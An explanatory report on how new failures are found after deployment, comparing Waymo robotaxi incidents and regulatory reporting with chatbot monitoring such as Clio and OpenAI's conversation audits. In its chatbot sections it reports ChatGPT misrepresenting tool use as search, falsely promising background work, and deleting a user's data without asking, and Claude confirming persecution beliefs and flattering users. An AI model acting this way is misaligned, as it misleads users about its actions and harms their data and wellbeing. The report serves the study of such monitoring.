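# How new failure modes are found after deployment in robotaxi fleets and chatbots

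## What is a failure mode, and why are some found only after deployment?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, and a chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Developers test both before releasing them to the public, but both still fail in public use in ways the tests did not reveal. Much of the work of making them safer is noticing these failures, fixing them and checking that the fixes keep working.

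On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into the same construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways the following week and dated similar incidents to 18 May. Waymo said the construction-zone events caused no collisions or injuries.

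In the chatbot case, a user asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request could have meant either clearing cells in certain columns or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI study of live conversations, lists this among the failures that automated reviewers found, and notes that the error would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

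### Terms

A failure mode is a kind of wrong behaviour with a common cause or description, and a failure instance is one occurrence of it. The three cars of 5 November provide three instances of one failure mode. Waymo describes it in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* as entering a closed freeway lane and continuing to drive in it. Whether the car that tried to pass the highway patrol shows the same failure mode depends on the wording, and so does any count of failure modes. "Disregards a temporary traffic restriction" covers all four cars, while "enters a lane closed for construction" covers only three.

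An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver within set conditions. Those conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, make up its operational design domain. In November 2025, Waymo expanded its domain for paying riders to include freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A scenario is a sequence of events in traffic, such as a car cutting in and then braking. Engineers test driving software against a stored set of scenarios called a scenario catalog.

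Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. The usual units are miles or rides for cars and the assistant's turns in a conversation for chatbots. The discovery rate is the number of new failure modes found per unit of exposure, so the second and third cars in the construction zone don't count as new discoveries.

Traffic law and physical harm settle most questions about what counts as a failure for a car, but a chatbot's developer has to write much of the standard itself. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Usage Policies, which set out what its users may do. The Excel macro was a minor breach of the Model Spec, because the model should state its assumptions and ask when a request is unclear. In another of Sheahan's cases, the model polished a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan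 thinks this probably didn't breach the Model Spec and treats it as misuse by a human, which falls under the Usage Policies. If OpenAI rewrote either document, the list of known failures would change even if the model stayed the same. Sheahan also expects that starting from users' reactions will help to find places where the Model Spec gives too little guidance.

### The size of the two deployments

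Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). The public figure has barely changed since. On 17 November a spokesperson cited "over half a million trips each week", and FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly number on its two previous earnings calls. Regulators' data, which allow a partial check, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week in that state alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

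Waymo's weekly mileage has to be estimated from the difference between two cumulative totals. In a June post, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through March 2026. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million for five areas through June. The difference is about 51 million miles in 13 weeks, or roughly 4 million a week. The whole fleet drives somewhat more because Waymo also operates elsewhere.

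Whether to measure exposure in rides or miles depends on the failure. Hubbard finds that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger, and an empty car can enter a construction zone as easily as a full one, so miles are the better measure for that failure. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, mentions a lawsuit by a cyclist who says that a Waymo stopped beside a bike lane and a rider opened a door into her path. That kind of failure needs a passenger, so the number of drop-offs is the natural measure.

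ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI gave the newer figure at a press briefing in December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). A weekly user may send one message or several hundred, so the number of assistant turns is probably far larger.

### Why testing leaves a remainder

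If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each unit of exposure, it occurs *p* × *n* times on average over *n* units. If the occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. The table applies these formulas to an imagined test program of 1 million miles and to a fleet that drives 4 million miles in a week.

| The failure occurs once in | Average count in the test program | Chance that the test program shows it at all | Average count in one fleet week |
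|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 10 | over 99.9% | 40 |
| 2 million miles | 0.5 | 39% | 2 |
| 100 million miles | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04 |

The middle row shows a typical failure mode discovered after deployment. More often than not, the test program ends without a single instance, and the fleet then produces about two every week. This can happen even when the testing was careful. The gap between testing and deployment is wider for a chatbot. A bad reply that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 100,000. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users received only one reply a week, the bad reply would appear about 120 times a week.

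The bottom row shows that even the fleet takes a long time to encounter rare events. Waymo's own rate for crashes with serious injury or death, regardless of fault, is 0.01 per million miles, or one in 100 million. At 4 million miles a week, that is one such crash in about 25 weeks. The rate includes every cause, so a single failure mode behind a tenth of those crashes would produce one in nearly five years.

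The arithmetic overstates the chance that testing will reveal a failure, for two reasons. First, instances can cluster, as when one closed freeway lane caught three cars. If every instance of the middle-row failure came in threes, the average would stay at 0.5, but the chance of the test program showing it would fall from 39% to about 15%. Second, *p* depends on the mix of conditions. Test cars that seldom meet lane closures have a smaller *p* than a fleet that carries passengers at all hours, and you can't see this difference in the mileage.

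Besides ordinary driving, developers stage difficult situations on test tracks and in simulation. A staged situation can reveal in an afternoon a failure that would take a million miles of driving to encounter by chance. Staging works well for failures that somebody has thought of, so those left at release are disproportionately ones that developers didn't think to stage or staged in the wrong form.

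It may be more common for a company to anticipate a category of failure but not the form it takes. When Waymo opened freeways to riders, its software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann observed that construction and police activity can be different there, according to Baron. So the company knew about the category a year before the November incidents. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes unknown critical scenarios that contain a factor nobody had considered from those that combine familiar factors (heavy rain, glare, a sudden cut-in) in a way nobody had tried. Even a modest list of factors has too many combinations for any catalog to include.

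### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard vocabulary for this remainder, set out by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, but the specification has a gap or the system performs too poorly for the situation. It leaves electronic faults to a separate standard. The predecessor to ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives the example of a detector that recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then discards the object because its speed is implausible for one. The car disregards a person in front of it even though each rule in the software works as written.

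The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that the vehicle handles safely, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, and Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones. Area 4, for unknown harmless scenarios, is included for completeness. When someone discovers a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers can then move it to Area 1 by improving the system or restricting where and how it operates. Under the 2019 text, developers should make Area 3 as small as they can with an acceptable level of effort, which implies that some unknown hazardous scenarios will remain.

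Shrinking Area 3 does not necessarily make a car safer. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that under the 2022 standard the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the outcome is, so a developer could remove a hundred rare scenarios and leave the one that creates most of the risk. For the unknown scenarios, the developer has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, which is difficult because it means estimating the frequency of scenarios no one has yet seen. The developer must also define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, so under the standard, discovery after deployment is a normal part of the product's life.

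### From exposure to a checked repair

A failure that emerges in public use must go through six steps before it can be considered closed: exposure, detection, diagnosis, cataloging, repair, and a check of the repair. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes much of this sequence for cars, which it says should detect, record and report untested scenarios so that engineers can use them to develop and test updates.

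Exposure comes first, because the system has to meet the conditions that trigger the failure. In detection, a person or program notices that the behaviour was wrong. In diagnosis, engineers reproduce the event and identify its cause, for instance whether the car failed to see the cones or saw them but misread what they meant. They then add the case to a catalog with a criterion for passing, so they can test later versions on it. For the Excel macro, the stored case would be the user's ambiguous request, and the chatbot would pass by asking which deletion the user wants or by choosing one that the user can undo.

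A repair may mean new software, further training of a model, or withdrawal from the conditions that cause trouble. Waymo has withdrawn from freeways twice. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported, and it paused them again in November. By the second pause, closed freeway lanes had become a known hazard (Area 2 in ISO 21448) and remained one. Checking a repair is therefore a separate step, and it has to include behaviour on the road as well as passing the stored test. A separate federal inquiry of November 2026, into Waymos that drove past stopped school buses, began because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

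### Where driving and chat differ

A crash leaves physical evidence, and US rules require robotaxi operators to report even minor ones. In 41% of the reported collisions that Waymo analyses, which exclude those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. A harmful chatbot answer can look like any other answer, and Sheahan found some failures that the users themselves seemed not to notice. Some robotaxi failures also leave no physical evidence. If a car drives along a closed lane without hitting anything, somebody has to see it or film it for the failure to be found.

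Some chatbot users also work hard at jailbreaks, which are inputs made to get a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. Few road users try to make a robotaxi misbehave, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from its scope, although it includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. The *p* × *n* argument doesn't hold for jailbreaks, because a string of words that no ordinary user would type in a billion conversations becomes common once someone has found that it works and posted it online.

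Finally, a robotaxi drives only within an operational design domain. The domain may contain many combinations of conditions, but it excludes most of the world, and an operator can redraw it within days, as Waymo did with freeways. Chatbots have no equivalent boundary, since even Sheahan's short list of failures covers topics as different as an earthquake's epicentre and dating advice, and OpenAI cannot exclude ambiguous requests from the service.

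## How do robotaxi operators and regulators learn of new failures?

The three Waymos that entered the construction zone on 5 November hit nothing, so the company had no crash to report. The cars' logs, remote staff, passengers, police and other people's cameras can still reveal such a failure. An operator has access to most of these sources, while a regulator sees what the operator must report and whatever outsiders happen to notice.

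### Disengagements

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to count disengagements, which occur when the human driver or the system switches off automated driving. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual summary of its test miles, its disengagements and the reasons for them.

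Disengagement counts are hard to compare between companies because the definition leaves the test driver and the employer to judge what safe operation requires. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt tests more safely than one that lets the car try to resolve the situation, but it will report more disengagements. The counts also depend on where the cars drive. Ten disengagements in 10,000 miles of downtown San Francisco may reflect better software than one in 10,000 miles of quiet suburb. A company can therefore lower its count by testing on easy roads, where it learns least.

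The reports also left out a lot of driving. They covered vehicles under a testing permit, but companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service under a deployment permit. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

Once a company removes the human driver, nobody on board can take over. The definition of a disengagement also covered driverless cars whose automation had to be deactivated for safety. But a driverless car in difficulty can keep its automation on while it slows down, stops or requests advice from a remote worker, and none of these is a disengagement. The number of disengagements can therefore fall almost to zero without any improvement in the software.

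The explanation for a single disengagement can still be very informative, and annual totals don't include it. In October 2021, the driving system of a Pony.ai test vehicle shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the vehicle crashed into a street sign. Investigators found that a diagnostic function could treat a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the vehicle's location. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

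### What California collects instead

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles traveled. They must also report collisions under every type of permit, even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

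An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company's report must state how long the car was stopped, what people tried before taking manual control, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once, which would suggest a common cause. Previously, the DMV learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news.

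The new definition could still exclude many stops that cause serious disruption, because it doesn't cover a car that moves off by itself or after a remote worker's advice, however long it blocked the road. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. According to the California State Assembly paper, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot.

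The other two event reports are also narrower than they sound. Companies have to report hard braking only for vehicles on a testing permit, so cars in commercial service are exempt. The rule on system failures covers cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably. A takeover because the software was about to make a mistake without malfunctioning would have been a disengagement under the old rules, but it doesn't clearly count as a system failure under the new ones.

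### Onboard triggers and uploaded logs

A robotaxi records far more than these reports contain. After a police notice, for example, the DMV can request video, the car's speed and acceleration, its distance from objects in its path, and its steering and braking commands. People cannot watch everything a fleet records, so an operator needs software that uses rules, called triggers, to pick out the moments worth uploading and reviewing.

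California's definition of hard braking works as a trigger. It applies when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. An operator can write similar rules for anything the car measures, and only the operator sees the results unless a regulator asks for them.

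Triggers of this kind miss errors that the car makes while driving smoothly. In a November 2026 recall filing, Waymo reported that a car could enter a closed freeway lane and continue at high speed, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Such a car might not brake hard or detect any fault. To find the event in its logs, the operator would need a rule that looks for other signs, such as cones between the car and the open lanes. An engineer would probably write that rule only after thinking of the failure.

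Logs are more useful once investigators know from another source, such as a collision, which moment to examine. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection for an officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo's analysis, which drew on the recorded data, found that its software did not reliably keep obeying the signal while the officer was out of sight.

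### Remote assistance requests

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle that has requested help. They might tell the car which way to go around an obstacle, but they do not steer it. Each request shows when and where the software could not manage alone, so an operator can sort the requests by situation to find recurring problems. If ten cars request help at the same junction in one morning, engineers have good reason to investigate it.

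California now requires licences and training for remote assistants, but its new reports do not include the number of requests for help or the reasons for them, so only the operator routinely sees this record. The record also covers only situations that the car identifies as difficult, so it can miss errors such as classifying a closed lane as open.

Remote staff can also be among the first to learn of a crash. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries.

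### Crash reports to NHTSA

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets two reporting deadlines.

| Deadline | Crashes of automated driving systems that companies must report |
|---|---|
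| Five calendar days after the company has notice | Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deploys; a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the month after the company has notice | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000; crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object |

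A crash counts if the automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without this margin, a company could leave out a crash like Pony.ai's, in which the system switched off just before impact. A crash also counts if the automated vehicle allegedly contributed to it without being hit. The company is considered to have notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, and it can't wait until it has verified the facts.

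The June 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting requirement, NHTSA explains that the limits filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. The agency considers minor "fender benders" less likely to help its investigations.

Robotaxi companies no longer have to report a rear-end collision if the damage is small and nobody is hurt. This saves work but may hide some failures for longer, because a cluster of such collisions could be the first sign of a braking fault. NHTSA once investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over complaints of inappropriate hard braking that had led to several rear-end collisions, and Cruise issued a software recall.

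A larger gap in the Order is that it covers only physical impacts. An operator does not have to report a car that drives along a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus without touching anything. Several commenters asked NHTSA to widen the reports, but in May 2026 the agency left them unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage, partly because of the burden on companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. Without mileage, a rise in one company's reports may mean only that its fleet has grown. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of possible defects and does not intend them for comparing companies.

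NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems. The California State Assembly paper counts 927 reported crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, so NHTSA's estimate either allows for a lot of growth or is too high. Someone has to read each report and decide whether it describes a new failure mode or a known one.

### Riders and the public

A passenger may notice an error that the car does not detect. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo when it drove through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he described construction signs, lights and the car speeding up, details that an engineer can use to start investigating. But the cars often drive empty, and a passenger who is looking at a phone may miss a brief violation.

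People outside the car see different failures, mostly those that get in their way. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of 911 calls about automated vehicles that blocked traffic or drove erratically. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the unplanned stops. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were around, and it believed many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911. More calls from a district may mean that cars fail there more often or that more people are there to see the failures.

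NHTSA also receives complaints from the public. It uses them, along with police and media reports, to decide what to investigate and to check whether companies have reported the crashes they should.

### Police notices

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it, because police could cite driverless cars only for parking violations, according to AutoSpies. Since 1 July 2026, California officers who see an alleged traffic violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, according to the law firm Covington in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

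The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance documents. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as a clear danger to others. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and whether the automated system was engaged.

This gives regulators a record of some failures that cause no crash, but the DMV gets that record from the company that allegedly broke the law. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the California State Assembly paper, it is unclear how they could check that the company had passed the notice on. The rules also set no specific penalty for a notice. Because the officer has to place the notice inside the vehicle, the procedure works better for a car at the roadside than for one moving along a freeway.

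### Videos and records made by outsiders

Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers on 6 November during a traffic break to clear debris. Passengers in another car filmed it, and their video made the failure public, drawing more than 3.3 million views. The highway patrol confirmed the event to a local television station but said it had not communicated with Waymo about it. Waymo may already have found the failure in its own logs, but it had not answered the station's questions when the story appeared.

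Outsiders also compiled much of the early evidence on school buses. A letter from the Austin school district cited 19 documented incidents of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, raised the letter with Waymo in an email of 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and asked whether the company had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

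Waymo knew of more incidents involving closed freeway lanes than it had told the public about. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The DMV's public statement on its freeway ban had mentioned four cars, the three in the construction zone and the one at the traffic break, so it left out at least seven of the eleven incidents. Unless local news had already reported them, most of the incidents became public only through the filing of 19 November.

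Waymo had known of the problem for at least 13 days by then. On 6 November, it had changed the conditions in which its cars could operate to keep them out of closed lanes. There had been no collisions, so it did not have to report the incidents individually under NHTSA's crash order. Federal law separately requires manufacturers to report safety defects, whether or not anyone has crashed, and they do so through a recall filing.

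### The Cruise case and targeted restrictions

In August 2023, days after Cruise won approval to run its commercial service 24 hours a day in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it thought too drastic, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise had video of the whole sequence. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

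The video ended before the Cruise car moved off after hitting a person, which was the failure that engineers and regulators most needed to understand. Because a human driver had caused the first impact, an account without that later movement would have made the Cruise car look like an unlucky participant in someone else's crash. The DMV knew about the crash but depended on Cruise for the details. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it, keeping the technology for a driver-assistance system in its personal vehicles.

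The April 2026 rules give the DMV more choices. It can limit a fleet's size, speeds and hours, restrict the places, road types and weather in which it operates, or require a human on board. It can also demand information from a company through a preliminary notice and take action if the company fails to respond. A regulator that can restrict one kind of road may be willing to act on less evidence than it would need to close an entire service.

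The freeway ban of 11 November 2026 was a restriction of this type. Waymo could still carry passengers on surface streets. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo will again learn from their takeovers where its software needs help, although California no longer requires companies to count them.

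## How do AI developers find failures in their own chat traffic?

A chatbot leaves a fuller record of its failures than a car does, because the conversation is itself the log. But these logs are hard to review because people send chatbots millions of messages a day, many of them private, and a simple rule like California's threshold for hard braking would rarely catch a bad answer. Developers therefore use language models to read conversations in bulk, and people check a small part of the results.

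### From conversations to clusters

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, built by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a model answers a set question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

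An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, k. It places k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model reads examples from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and summary. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any whose summary still contains private information. Analysts browse the remaining clusters and investigate those that look odd.

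Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, which is easier than grouping rare failures, and the researchers acknowledge that its clustering can handle unusual topics badly.

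The failures that the clusters can reveal depend on the question the model answers at the start. If the model only names the task, the Excel macro that deleted a user's data ends up among thousands of successful spreadsheet requests. The macro could end up beside other cases of destructive code if the model describes what the assistant did and how the user reacted.

Clio also misses some failures because it removes clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from chat summaries like Clio's, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum would hide any pattern rarer than one in 20,000. Anthropic drops the minimum for safety investigations, in which a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single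 case of extreme misuse.

### What Clio found that classifiers had missed

Anthropic already had classifiers, programs that check each conversation for particular kinds of forbidden content. Clio uncovered a spam operation that no check of single conversations could have caught, because each request was acceptable on its own. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic banned them.

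To look for gaps in the classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the clusters where they differed pointed to possible classifier errors. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also flagged harmless material, including résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

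Claude may still have refused in a conversation that the classifiers missed, so these gaps are failures of monitoring and not necessarily bad answers. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct. If Claude and the classifiers overlooked the same kind of harm, the two measures would agree and nobody would investigate.

### From what users ask to what Claude does

Anthropic's later studies applied the same tools to Claude's own behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" against written descriptions. The larger model then summarised the behaviour in them, and the researchers clustered the summaries.

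About 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) from 12 to 19 December 2025 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one cluster, Claude answered users' claims of surveillance and persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and seldom questioned those claims. In 0.048% of all conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user appeared from the text to have actually adopted a distorted belief.

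That interval is narrow because the sample is large, and it accounts only for sampling error. The screening model missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the grader's scores were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that labeled every "moderate" case "severe" would pass it and still badly inflate the count of severe cases.

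A narrower study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked at sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or giving way to them. Roughly 6% of its million randomly chosen conversations sought personal guidance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, a classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophantic guidance conversations made up only about 0.5% of the whole sample (9% of 6%), so how serious the problem looks depends on the denominator.

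### Counting known failures and finding unknown ones

The sycophancy classifier is a fixed grader, meaning it applies the same criteria to every conversation. This lets a developer compare topics, months or models, but the classifier can't identify a type of failure that its criteria don't describe. It either misses a new failure or counts it under the closest existing category.

In a failure called "calculator hacking", ChatGPT used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies this as the only new kind of misalignment found in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A grader for forbidden sexual content would pass such a reply. A grader for lies about tools might catch some instances, but its total would not show that the model had acquired a particular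 new habit. Open-ended auditing, in which a model looks for anything wrong, can detect it. The study also applies this auditing to replies generated before release.

Sharma and colleagues ran into the other problem, miscounting. One of their graders was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged users who demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". The researchers could not see this error from the grader's total, but found it when they clustered descriptions of the flagged conversations. The reversed cases were the second most common type in the clusters they examined.

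For open-ended search at OpenAI, Sheahan had reasoning models start with conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and judge whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. This method can find failures that a grader would miss if it read messages one at a time. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer to continue.

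To check the method, Sheahan clustered the judges' findings and recovered differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real behaviour, but it doesn't show how many unnoticed failures they miss. Sheahan also measured the judges' accuracy on a test set with more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of what they flag in practice.

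Running a reasoning model on every conversation is expensive. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating.

Open-ended search is a poor way to count failures, however. Clio can produce several clusters for one behaviour, and an analyst who asks for more clusters will get more apparent failure modes from the same conversations. To measure how often a new failure occurs, a developer therefore needs to write a fixed grader for it and run that grader over the traffic. OpenAI found that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

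### Ratings and complaints

Users can also report failures, but few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and these ratings appeared in 2% of conversations.

People complain more often in the conversation itself. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) found satisfied or dissatisfied remarks in 12.8% of 148,715 public multi-turn chats, with dissatisfied remarks in over twice as many chats as satisfied ones. Complaints like these are often more useful than a thumbs-down because users tend to say what went wrong.

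Writing a comment takes more effort than clicking a rating. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 23 said they rated answers every time they used ChatGPT, but only 3 said they wrote comments every time. A developer who relies on written complaints therefore hears from a small and unusually motivated group.

The scarcity of ratings matters more because the people who give them may be atypical or fail to recognise bad answers. Users may even like a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate, so a developer who searched only conversations with thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss them. Ratings are also used in training, where they can encourage flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

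Whether users complain later depends on the harm. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted came back and said they regretted sending them. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held those beliefs, so they saw no reason to complain.

Ratings and bug reports also give staff conversations that they have permission to read. For a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic had people check Claude's labels on chats submitted this way. The check therefore covered only users who send feedback, and the labels could be less accurate on other users' chats.

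### Published figures on distress

The most widely relevant rates that a developer has published concern users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users in each of three groups. The third column converts these shares to numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users a week | Share of messages |
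|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the number of people. In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

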